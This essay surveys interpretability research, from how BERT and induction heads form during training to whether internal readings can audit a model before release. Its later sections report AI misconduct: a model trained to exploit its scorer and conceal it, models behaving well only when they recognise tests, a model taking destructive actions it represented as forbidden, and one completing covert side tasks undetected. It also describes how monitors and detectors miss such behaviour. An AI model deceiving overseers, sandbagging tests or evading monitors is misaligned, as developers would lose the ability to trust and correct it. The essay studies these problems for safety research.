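Saphra takes an example from biology in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with swirls and speckles that differ from one bird to the next. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that the markings help a prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays eggs in prinia nests. European scientists had assumed that the markings were camouflage, but that doesn't explain why every bird has its own pattern. Later evidence also supports Swynnerton. When birds that suffer from such parasites spread to an island without them, their eggs gradually lose their intricate markings.

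Structures in a network can mislead researchers in similar ways. A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training but no longer is. It may also be a side effect that never helped the network. A structure may compete with one that formed earlier, or depend on it, as a complex eye depends on light-sensitive cells.

Image networks contain units that respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra said that networks perform better when researchers prevent these units from developing, though it is natural to assume that the networks need them. Biderman and colleagues describe the units as a vestige of early training.

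Disabling part of a finished network is a stronger test than observing it, but Saphra thinks it can also mislead. If a model's French gets worse when someone switches off a unit, the unit may just interact strongly with many other parts. Even a vestigial structure can be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage. The test can also miss a structure that no longer matters but was essential for reaching the final solution during training.

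Saphra concedes that watching the training process isn't enough either. Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so causal claims require interventions. She also accepts that some simple claims can be established without knowing how a system developed. People knew that eyes see long before anyone knew how eyes evolved, and researchers can establish from the finished network alone that a unit responds to French text.

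### How BERT learns grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which Saphra co-authored, applies this approach to BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Like other transformers, BERT has attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on the others. If "nests" is hidden in "the bird builds ugly nests", one head may draw mostly on "ugly", which describes the missing word, and another on "builds", the verb whose object it is. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

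Studies of finished networks gave conflicting evidence about how much these heads matter. In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that matched particular grammatical relations, and Elena Voita and colleagues found that removing such heads damaged performance more than removing others. If the heads give a network its grammar, networks whose attention matches grammar more closely should do better on BLiMP, the grammar test described earlier. Chen and colleagues found no such correlation when they compared 25 finished BERT networks that differed only in their random seeds.

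The course of training was much clearer. About 20,000 steps in, attention abruptly began to match grammatical relations, and the loss fell steeply. As soon as the match levelled off, BLiMP scores began to climb. These changes came in the same order in all three runs studied closely.

To find out whether the first change caused the second, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training objective:

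loss = prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ penalises this kind of attention, and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

| Syntactic attention during training | Prediction loss | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

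Suppressing the attention pattern prevented the jump in grammatical ability, and rewarding the pattern made both it and the jump appear earlier. This is good evidence that some of BERT's grammatical ability depends on the pattern. Networks with the pattern suppressed still scored well above chance, so some of the ability doesn't depend on it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may have affected something closely related to the pattern instead of the pattern itself.

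The table also shows that more of this structure is not necessarily better. Rewarding it left grammar unchanged and made the network much worse at predicting words. Briefly suppressing it helped a little, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to competition between syntactic attention and another way of predicting words, which the networks found after about 6,000 steps without syntactic attention. When the penalty ended well before then, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. When it ended much later, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never happened. Results were worst when the penalty ended while the network was switching to the other method. Examining a finished BERT could not have revealed these effects.

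### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found a similar turning point in models that predict the next word. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, the head makes B more likely the next time A appears. This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first gives each word information about the word before it, and the second uses that information to find what followed A last time and copy it. The procedure works even on random sequences, so it can't rely on memorised phrases.

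Olsson and colleagues measured how much models benefit from earlier text by comparing the loss on the 50th token with the loss on the 500th. The gap was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed while the gap was rising. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

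The models' mistakes changed as one would expect from an induction head. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name. But they got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times it appeared before.

Models with only one layer can't form induction heads, and they never showed the jump. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a single layer could combine information about a word and the one before it. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump, and larger models showed it earlier in training. In small trained models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit the models got from earlier text.

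For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence, in some cases from just 15 points in training. They suggest that models may learn at this stage to pass results from one layer to the next, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that use earlier text.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that when induction heads form depends on how often pairs of words repeat, the length of the training texts, and the number of texts the model sees per step (the batch size). With larger batches, induction heads form after fewer steps but more tokens.

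Induction heads also illustrate Saphra's categories. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small network whose first-layer heads directly improved the output early in training. By the end, this direct route had become vestigial, and cutting it lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 per cent. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracks heads that represent which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Many of these task heads began as induction heads, but no induction head began as a task head. Copying may therefore be a step towards recognising tasks, though this evidence is only observational.

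### Following features across checkpoints

Researchers can also follow thousands of features at once. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used Pythia, a family of models whose developers released 154 checkpoints, or saved copies, from each training run. Feature dictionaries trained separately are hard to compare, so they trained one dictionary on 32 checkpoints together. Each feature has a strength at every checkpoint, which shows when the feature appears and whether it lasts.

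Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. The loss had already fallen steeply by then, but the model had mainly learned how often words and pairs of words occur. Features that respond to the previous word appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features for continuing repeated patterns mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

In "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to match the verb to "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the model's performance on this task.

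Complex features tended to appear later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing. The complexity scores for the 100 features came from another language model, which makes the correlation less certain.

The timing also depends on what is measured. Pythia trained on about 2 million tokens per step, so its features for repeated patterns mostly appeared after 20 billion tokens, well after the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap, but a head can also start copying long before a dictionary has separate features for the patterns the head handles. A claim that an ability emerged at a certain step is therefore incomplete without the measure used to detect it.

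### Calculating the course of training

In all this research, people observed training runs and then tried to explain them. Simon and colleagues hope instead to calculate from first principles what will happen during training. In April 2026, they proposed calling this programme "learning mechanics", by analogy with the physics of how forces move objects. Like Hasson and colleagues, they point out that nothing about training is hidden. They think it is hard to explain because it is complex.

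Deep linear networks are one case that researchers can already solve. The simplest is the network from the discussion of backpropagation, whose output is w₂w₁x. Let x be 1 and start both weights at 0.01, so the first output is 0.0001. With squared error and a small step size η, the number of steps until the output is halfway to a target s is approximately

ln(s/0.0001 − 1) ÷ (4ηs)

The same method gives the steps needed to reach any other fraction of the target. With η at 0.0005, the results are:

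| Target | 10% of the way | Halfway | 90% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,050 steps | 1,320 steps | 1,600 steps |
| 1 | 3,510 steps | 4,610 steps | 5,700 steps |

The one-weight network learned fastest at the start. The two-weight network seems to learn nothing for a long time and then improves quickly, because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight. While both weights are near zero, neither changes much, but as one grows, the other changes faster. Training can therefore produce a sudden improvement without any change in the data or the update rule.

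In 2013, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the learning equations for linear networks with many inputs and outputs. Starting from small weights, these networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first, each in its own burst. But linear networks can compute only what a single linear layer can, so the result helps explain the timing of learning much more than how BERT handles grammar. It offers a possible explanation for the bursts in BERT's training, but doesn't show that they have the same cause.

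Simon and colleagues don't expect their theory to describe every detail of a network, which they say would make it as useless as a map the size of the world. Learning mechanics would predict broad quantities, such as how the loss falls, while mechanistic interpretability would describe particular mechanisms. They call learning mechanics the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology. The division is sensible because the formula above doesn't include what the output means, and a circuit diagram doesn't show when the circuit will form. Simon and colleagues admit that theory still plays little part in how engineers train networks day to day.

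### Why a learner might switch solutions

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which offers another explanation for sudden changes. In many traditional statistical models, each parameter has one best value. But if the target for the w₂w₁ network is 4, the weights could be 2 and 2, 1 and 4, or any other pair whose product is 4. Statisticians call models with this kind of freedom singular.

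The theory measures this freedom by how fast the set of acceptable weights shrinks as the permitted error falls. If two weights must each take one exact value, cutting the permitted squared error by a factor of 100 makes the acceptable area 100 times smaller. For the w₂w₁ network, the acceptable weights form a strip along a curve, and the same cut makes the strip only 10 times narrower. The learning coefficient, λ, is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the sense that its weights need less precision.

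With n training examples, the theory scores a solution at roughly

nL + λ ln n

where L is its average loss and a lower score is better. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 40. With 30,000 examples, the simple one scores about 9 points lower. With 32,000, the complex one scores about 9 points lower. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so the odds swing from about 10,000 to 1 for the simple solution to over 6,000 to 1 for the complex one. A small increase in data can therefore make the preferred solution change abruptly.

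This calculation applies to an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of the weights and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Gradient descent follows one path through the possible weights, so researchers have to test whether it makes the same switches. Ge and colleagues note that researchers can now estimate a local version of λ for large networks. A jump in the estimate between checkpoints would suggest that the network had reorganised, but researchers would still have to examine its internals to find out what had changed.

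### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose three increasingly demanding tests of whether researchers understand training. They should be able to predict a property of a network before training finishes, intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually design a procedure that reliably gives a network the properties they want. Passing doesn't prove they understand training, because someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier runs without knowing what causes it.

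Prediction works best for the overall loss. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to hundreds of training runs:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Engineers use formulas like this to plan expensive training runs and to notice early when one isn't going as expected.

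Particular abilities are much harder to predict, partly because they barely affect the average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If the probability a model assigns to those answers rises from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, the loss on them falls by 2.3, but the average loss falls by only 0.00023.

The way researchers score an ability can also make it seem to appear suddenly. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets 3 per cent of five-digit answers completely right. At 80 per cent per digit it gets 33 per cent right, and at 95 per cent it gets 77 per cent right. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a dispute over whether all sudden abilities are illusions of this kind. They probably aren't, since some jumps remain when researchers use continuous measures, as Chen and colleagues found for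 BERT.

Researchers have had some success explaining memorisation by how a model was trained. Biderman and colleagues describe a prediction that models would be more likely to memorise text that appeared later in training. The first experiments found no effect, but better methods later confirmed the prediction. Without training a large model, nobody can yet reliably predict which passages it will memorise.

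The experiments on BERT meet the second test for one property of a fairly small model. Designing a model to have a chosen property is further off. For example, engineers might want an image generator to show women in each profession in the proportions given by official employment figures. Biderman and colleagues report that matching the training pictures to those figures isn't enough, and that no known training method achieves the goal.

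### The same recipe with different results

The training recipe and data may not fully determine what a network learns. In 2020, Tom McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and used the same examples, differing only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. On ordinary test questions, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. But on questions like whether "the lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "the doctor visited the lawyer", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

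Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested whether the differences between these networks were a matter of degree. They blended the weights of pairs of networks in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. In the w₂w₁ network with a target of 4, the weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both fit perfectly, but their average, (0, 0), gives a squared error of 16. A rise in loss like this is a barrier between two distinct solutions, and the signs of the starting weights can determine which one training reaches.

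Juneja and colleagues found two clusters of networks. Blending two networks from the same cluster generally kept the loss low, while blending networks from different clusters raised it. Networks in one cluster tended to ignore word order and judge that the first sentence implied any second sentence made of the same words. Networks in the other cluster were sensitive to grammatical structure, but they used a different shortcut, judging that a sentence implied any complete phrase or clause within it. That shortcut fails on "if the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't imply that the artist slept.

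Saphra, who also worked on this study, worried that the networks in one cluster might just be learning more slowly. To check, the team examined checkpoints from networks learning a similar task, recognising duplicate questions. Some networks near the boundary moved to the better cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on. Researchers may therefore be able to tell early in training which strategy a network will end up with.

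The recipe therefore can't explain why one copy of BERT ignores word order and another doesn't. It can only explain why a copy might learn either shortcut, since both work on most of the training examples. The seed accounts for the difference, but only in the sense that repeating the run with the same seed should give the same result. A useful explanation would have to identify what happened early in the run to send it towards one cluster.

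Differences between seeds can also help researchers connect a network's structure to its behaviour. If a structure and a behaviour are correlated across many runs that differ only in their seed, they are more likely to be connected than if both appear in a single network. Biderman and colleagues cite a study that trained hundreds of small models and linked particular attention patterns to how the models handled unfamiliar cases. They also report that the broad mechanism for a task is often consistent across checkpoints and model sizes, while the individual units involved change considerably. In such cases, a theory of training is more likely to predict the mechanism than the units.

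Researchers can rarely study the largest models this way. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies seldom share checkpoints, even when they give outsiders some access to a model's internals, and that they share more than one training run even less often. Outsiders with only one finished model can't tell whether a structure is vestigial, or whether another seed would have produced a different one.

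## What interpretability must deliver to check a particular model

A doctor also has to judge a finished organ without a record of how it grew. Natural selection explains why people have hearts, but that explanation is the same for healthy and failing hearts.

Suppose a woman's father has hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease that thickens the heart muscle and can cause sudden death. If a single gene variant causes his disease, she has a 50 per cent chance of having inherited the variant. That is a good reason to examine her, but doctors can't tell from how the disease arises whether she has it. Even if she does, she may feel well and do fine on an exercise test. An ultrasound scan can show whether the wall of her heart is too thick, and the cardiologist can read the scan without knowing what every muscle cell is doing.

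A developer deciding whether to release a model has three similar kinds of evidence. The training recipe and data are like the family history, behavioural tests are like the exercise test, and readings of the model's internals are like the scan.

### Three questions about one model

| Question | Recipe and data | Behavioural tests | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did it give this answer? | What similar models tend to do | Which changes to the input change the answer | Some of the steps, for some prompts |
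| Does it have a hidden aim? | Whether training could have rewarded one | Signs of one, unless the model behaves differently under test | Possible evidence of one, but no proof that there is none |
| Will it fail in a new setting? | Likely gaps in the training data | Failure rates in settings like the tests | Particular failures, if the mechanism is known |

The first question can matter legally. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, points out that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. If a model rejects an applicant, the lender can rerun the application with a higher income, but, as with Anna's glasses, the lender has to guess what to change. It might never think to test whether the model had inferred the applicant's ethnicity from their postcode. Asking the model for its reasons is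 unreliable, as Claude's incorrect account of its own addition showed.

A hidden aim is one that a model pursues without its developers intending it and that its ordinary answers don't reveal. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three identified the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams used feature dictionaries, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so the exercise doesn't show that examining the model's internals would have been enough. The teams also knew there was something to find. When a search of an ordinary model finds nothing, the model may have no hidden aim, or the searchers may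 have missed one.

The third question is partly statistical. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that still allows about 300 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is uncertain in a new setting. Examining a model's internals helps most when someone understands the whole procedure, as with the written addition module that fails on long runs of carries, but nobody understands a large language model that well.

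### Amodei's case for a brain scan

Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant. Developers choose the recipe and the broad type of data, as a gardener chooses the species and the trellis, but they don't design the mechanisms that result. He lists human evolution and brain development among systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. Lillicrap and Kording would agree with all this, but Amodei wants the detail because he has to decide whether to deploy a particular system.

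He is most concerned about deception. He says that testing a model for deception by talking to it is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. He adds that opacity also makes it hard to prove that the danger is real. Without a way to catch a model planning to deceive, people have only theoretical arguments, which some find compelling and others absurd.

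He wants a check-up for models, like an MRI scan, with a high probability of finding problems such as deception, power-seeking and weaknesses in a model's safeguards. In 2025, he bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic set itself the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. He feared that this might be too late, since he thought AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had so far found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he believed that even a small one might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the share found would be 3 per cent or less.

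A scan would be valuable because it could fail for different reasons from a behavioural test. Suppose 1 per cent of models have a hidden aim, and models without one always pass both the test and the scan. If models with a hidden aim recognise the test and pass it 95 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability of a hidden aim only from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent. If they passed the scan only 10 per cent of the time, a clean scan would lower the probability from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

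Amodei warns developers against training models on the results of an interpretability scan. If engineers adjust a model until a deception detector stops responding, the deception may be gone, or it may have taken a form the detector misses, and engineers can't use the detector to tell which. Checking the detector repeatedly during training causes the same problem more slowly, because engineers keep the changes that happen to stop it from responding.

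### Complex systems and edge cases

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather, whose overall behaviour comes from many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

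Their argument from size is much like Lillicrap and Kording's, except that the weights of an advanced model now take up terabytes, perhaps a billion times more than an explanation a person can hold in mind. They add that a summary keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, which matters especially for safety because dangerous failures often occur in exceptional cases.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. Some maps that supposedly showed which parts of a picture mattered to a network barely changed when researchers randomized some of its layers. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but researchers found another pattern when they tried a different set of texts. A Google DeepMind team spent months studying one circuit in Chinchilla, but their explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly.

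One proposal is to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Researchers compare a model's activity when it is, for example, honest and dishonest, then strengthen or weaken the difference. Its proponents compare the approach to an MRI scan, which shows which regions of a brain are active without tracing a thought from neuron to neuron.

The argument from size is a weaker objection to a safety check than to a complete theory of the model. A cardiologist can find a leaking valve without a complete account of the heart, and a developer might likewise establish that a model has recognised a test without explaining its grammar or general knowledge. The point about exceptions is harder to answer, because a check for one known problem doesn't detect unknown ones. But studying a system only at a high level has the same weakness. The weather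 is also an imperfect comparison, because a model, unlike a storm, may behave differently when it is observed.

The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts gives a more hopeful reply in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists aren't discouraged by their harder task. Networks are certainly easier to experiment on, since researchers can record every unit and repeat a trial exactly. Having built them helps much less, because people designed the training process but didn't choose the weights it produced.

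### Judging methods by their use

Neel Nanda, who worked out how the small network does clock arithmetic, now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues announced that they had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. They were disappointed with their own and others' progress. The obstacles they list include self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part, so the experiment doesn't show what that part normally does. Another is that models now work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so researchers have to explain a procedure much more complicated than a single prediction.

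The team now judges a method by whether it helps with a specific task, such as discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately feature dictionaries reconstructed a model's activity. In hindsight, they didn't know how much accuracy they needed or what they could do with it. They learned more by testing a prediction about probes, which are simple classifiers that detect one thing in a model's activations, such as a harmful request. The team expected probes built from dictionary features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but mostly they didn't. Dictionaries were more useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

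Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic weakened this recognition with a steering vector, a pattern of activity that researchers add to a model or subtract from it.

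Suppose the method is applied to a model with two units. A prompt that looks like a test produces the activity (3, 1), and one that looks like ordinary use produces (1, 2). The difference, (2, −1), is a rough estimate of how the model represents being tested. If the activity during an audit is (4, 2), subtracting the difference leaves (2, 3), and the model continues computing from those values. Lindsey's team derived its best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. After subtraction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

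The result matters for a release decision because the unmodified tests had given false reassurance. But the rate in ordinary use may not be 8 per cent, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, and subtracting it could have disturbed something else. Nanda's team describe ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. The example also supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, since the researchers worked with a pattern across many units and didn't trace a mechanism.

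In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence, and called himself "a big convert to probes". *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers can't pursue understanding and measurable results side by side, because the measurements end up determining what they do. One commenter on the team's essay asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements.

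Nanda and his colleagues acknowledge that a lie detector which responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss more careful deception. They recommend checking regularly whether a task still represents the real problem. That helps, but researchers can check only for differences they have imagined, so they would still miss failures that nobody foresaw.

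### The case for full reverse engineering

The best reason to keep trying to explain whole networks is that they might fail in ways nobody has foreseen. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between starting with a concept, such as deception, and looking for the parts of the network that represent it, and reverse engineering, which starts with the parts and works out what each one does. Only reverse engineering could systematically reveal something that nobody had thought of. Lindsey's team could subtract the representation of being tested because they already suspected that it mattered.

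Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. Each step has unsolved problems. In the first, the feature dictionaries used to break up the network still lose a lot of information. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activity with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. If the missing part contains the dangerous exception, a complete description of the dictionary won't reveal it.

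Sharkey and colleagues want to explain the mechanisms behind a network's abilities as a means to particular scientific and engineering goals. Nanda and Lindsey are among their co-authors, so the disagreement is mainly about which research is likely to achieve such goals, and less about what interpretability is for. Nanda's team call ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and don't think it should stop, but they want it to pass the same practical tests as other methods.

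Goodfire sets a more ambitious goal in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. It hopes engineers will be able to notice a problem in a model, trace it to its root cause and make a precise edit, much as programmers debug software. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this optimism. Tracing a problem to its root cause would require knowing how the faulty representation formed, so even a complete reading of the finished weights wouldn't be enough. But for deciding whether to release a model, finding the fault matters more than knowing its origin.

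### Internal readings in Anthropic's 2026 assessments

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic says its alignment assessment used several methods that examine the model's internals, including feature dictionaries, the attribution graphs used to trace the Dallas example, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

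Some of the findings changed how Anthropic interpreted a model's behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The model's June system card reports that internal analyses indicated it was "aware" that these actions were transgressive while it took them. Engineers can train a model on where the limits are if it doesn't represent an action as forbidden, but more examples of the limits may not help if it does and acts anyway. However, "aware" is an interpretation of the activations, and a model can represent an action as wrong without that representation influencing what it does next.

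The card for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, included a less settled result. According to allthings.how, fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts in the basic behavioural audit mentioned evaluation, so someone reading only the text might have concluded that the model seldom recognised a test. But when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, its deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic acknowledged that the finding needed further work and released the model without fully resolving it. The internal evidence therefore weakened confidence in the behavioural tests but could not reliably replace them.

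Anthropic uses internal evidence in much the same way in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). Its section on how reliable the alignment assessment is uses analyses of model internals to check the other evidence. In the summary, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". It made this change because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not because of evidence from the weights. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, internal evidence will matter more because the written reasoning will be less reliable.

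The overall safety case also depends on the training recipe. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to produce misalignment, the training these models received, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic judges that each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and reaches "very unlikely" by combining them.

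Combining evidence this way works only if the separate reasons don't share a mistake. If two independent findings each reduce the odds of a problem tenfold, together they reduce them a hundredfold. But if earlier models passed their tests by recognising that they were being tested, and the new model does the same, experience with those models adds little to the new results. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Newer cards still depend on earlier assessments. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the alignment update for a model released in November as a "delta", or a change from what came before.

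Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) keeps the rating at "low" and refers to the August report for the reasons. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic emphasises the model's results on an automated behavioural audit, where it scored better than any earlier model across thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but says the testing still has limits. The record score is good evidence about behaviour in the simulations but, as Sonnet 4.5's perfect score illustrates, may be weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

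Outside reviewers have raised similar concerns about an earlier model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises Anthropic's candour but argues that monitors can't catch reasoning that a model never writes down, and that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises tests. Many of the evaluators are also Claude models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Internal methods could help detect unwritten reasoning and recognition of tests, but they would do less about shared assumptions if another Claude model interpreted the readings.

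Independent testers could address the third problem, but only if they have enough access. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks over ten business days. It examined how much the model might accelerate AI research and did not try to assess the model's alignment. METR had API access, which normally lets testers send prompts and read the output but not examine the activations. The team that failed to find the hidden aim in Marks and colleagues' exercise had the same kind of access.
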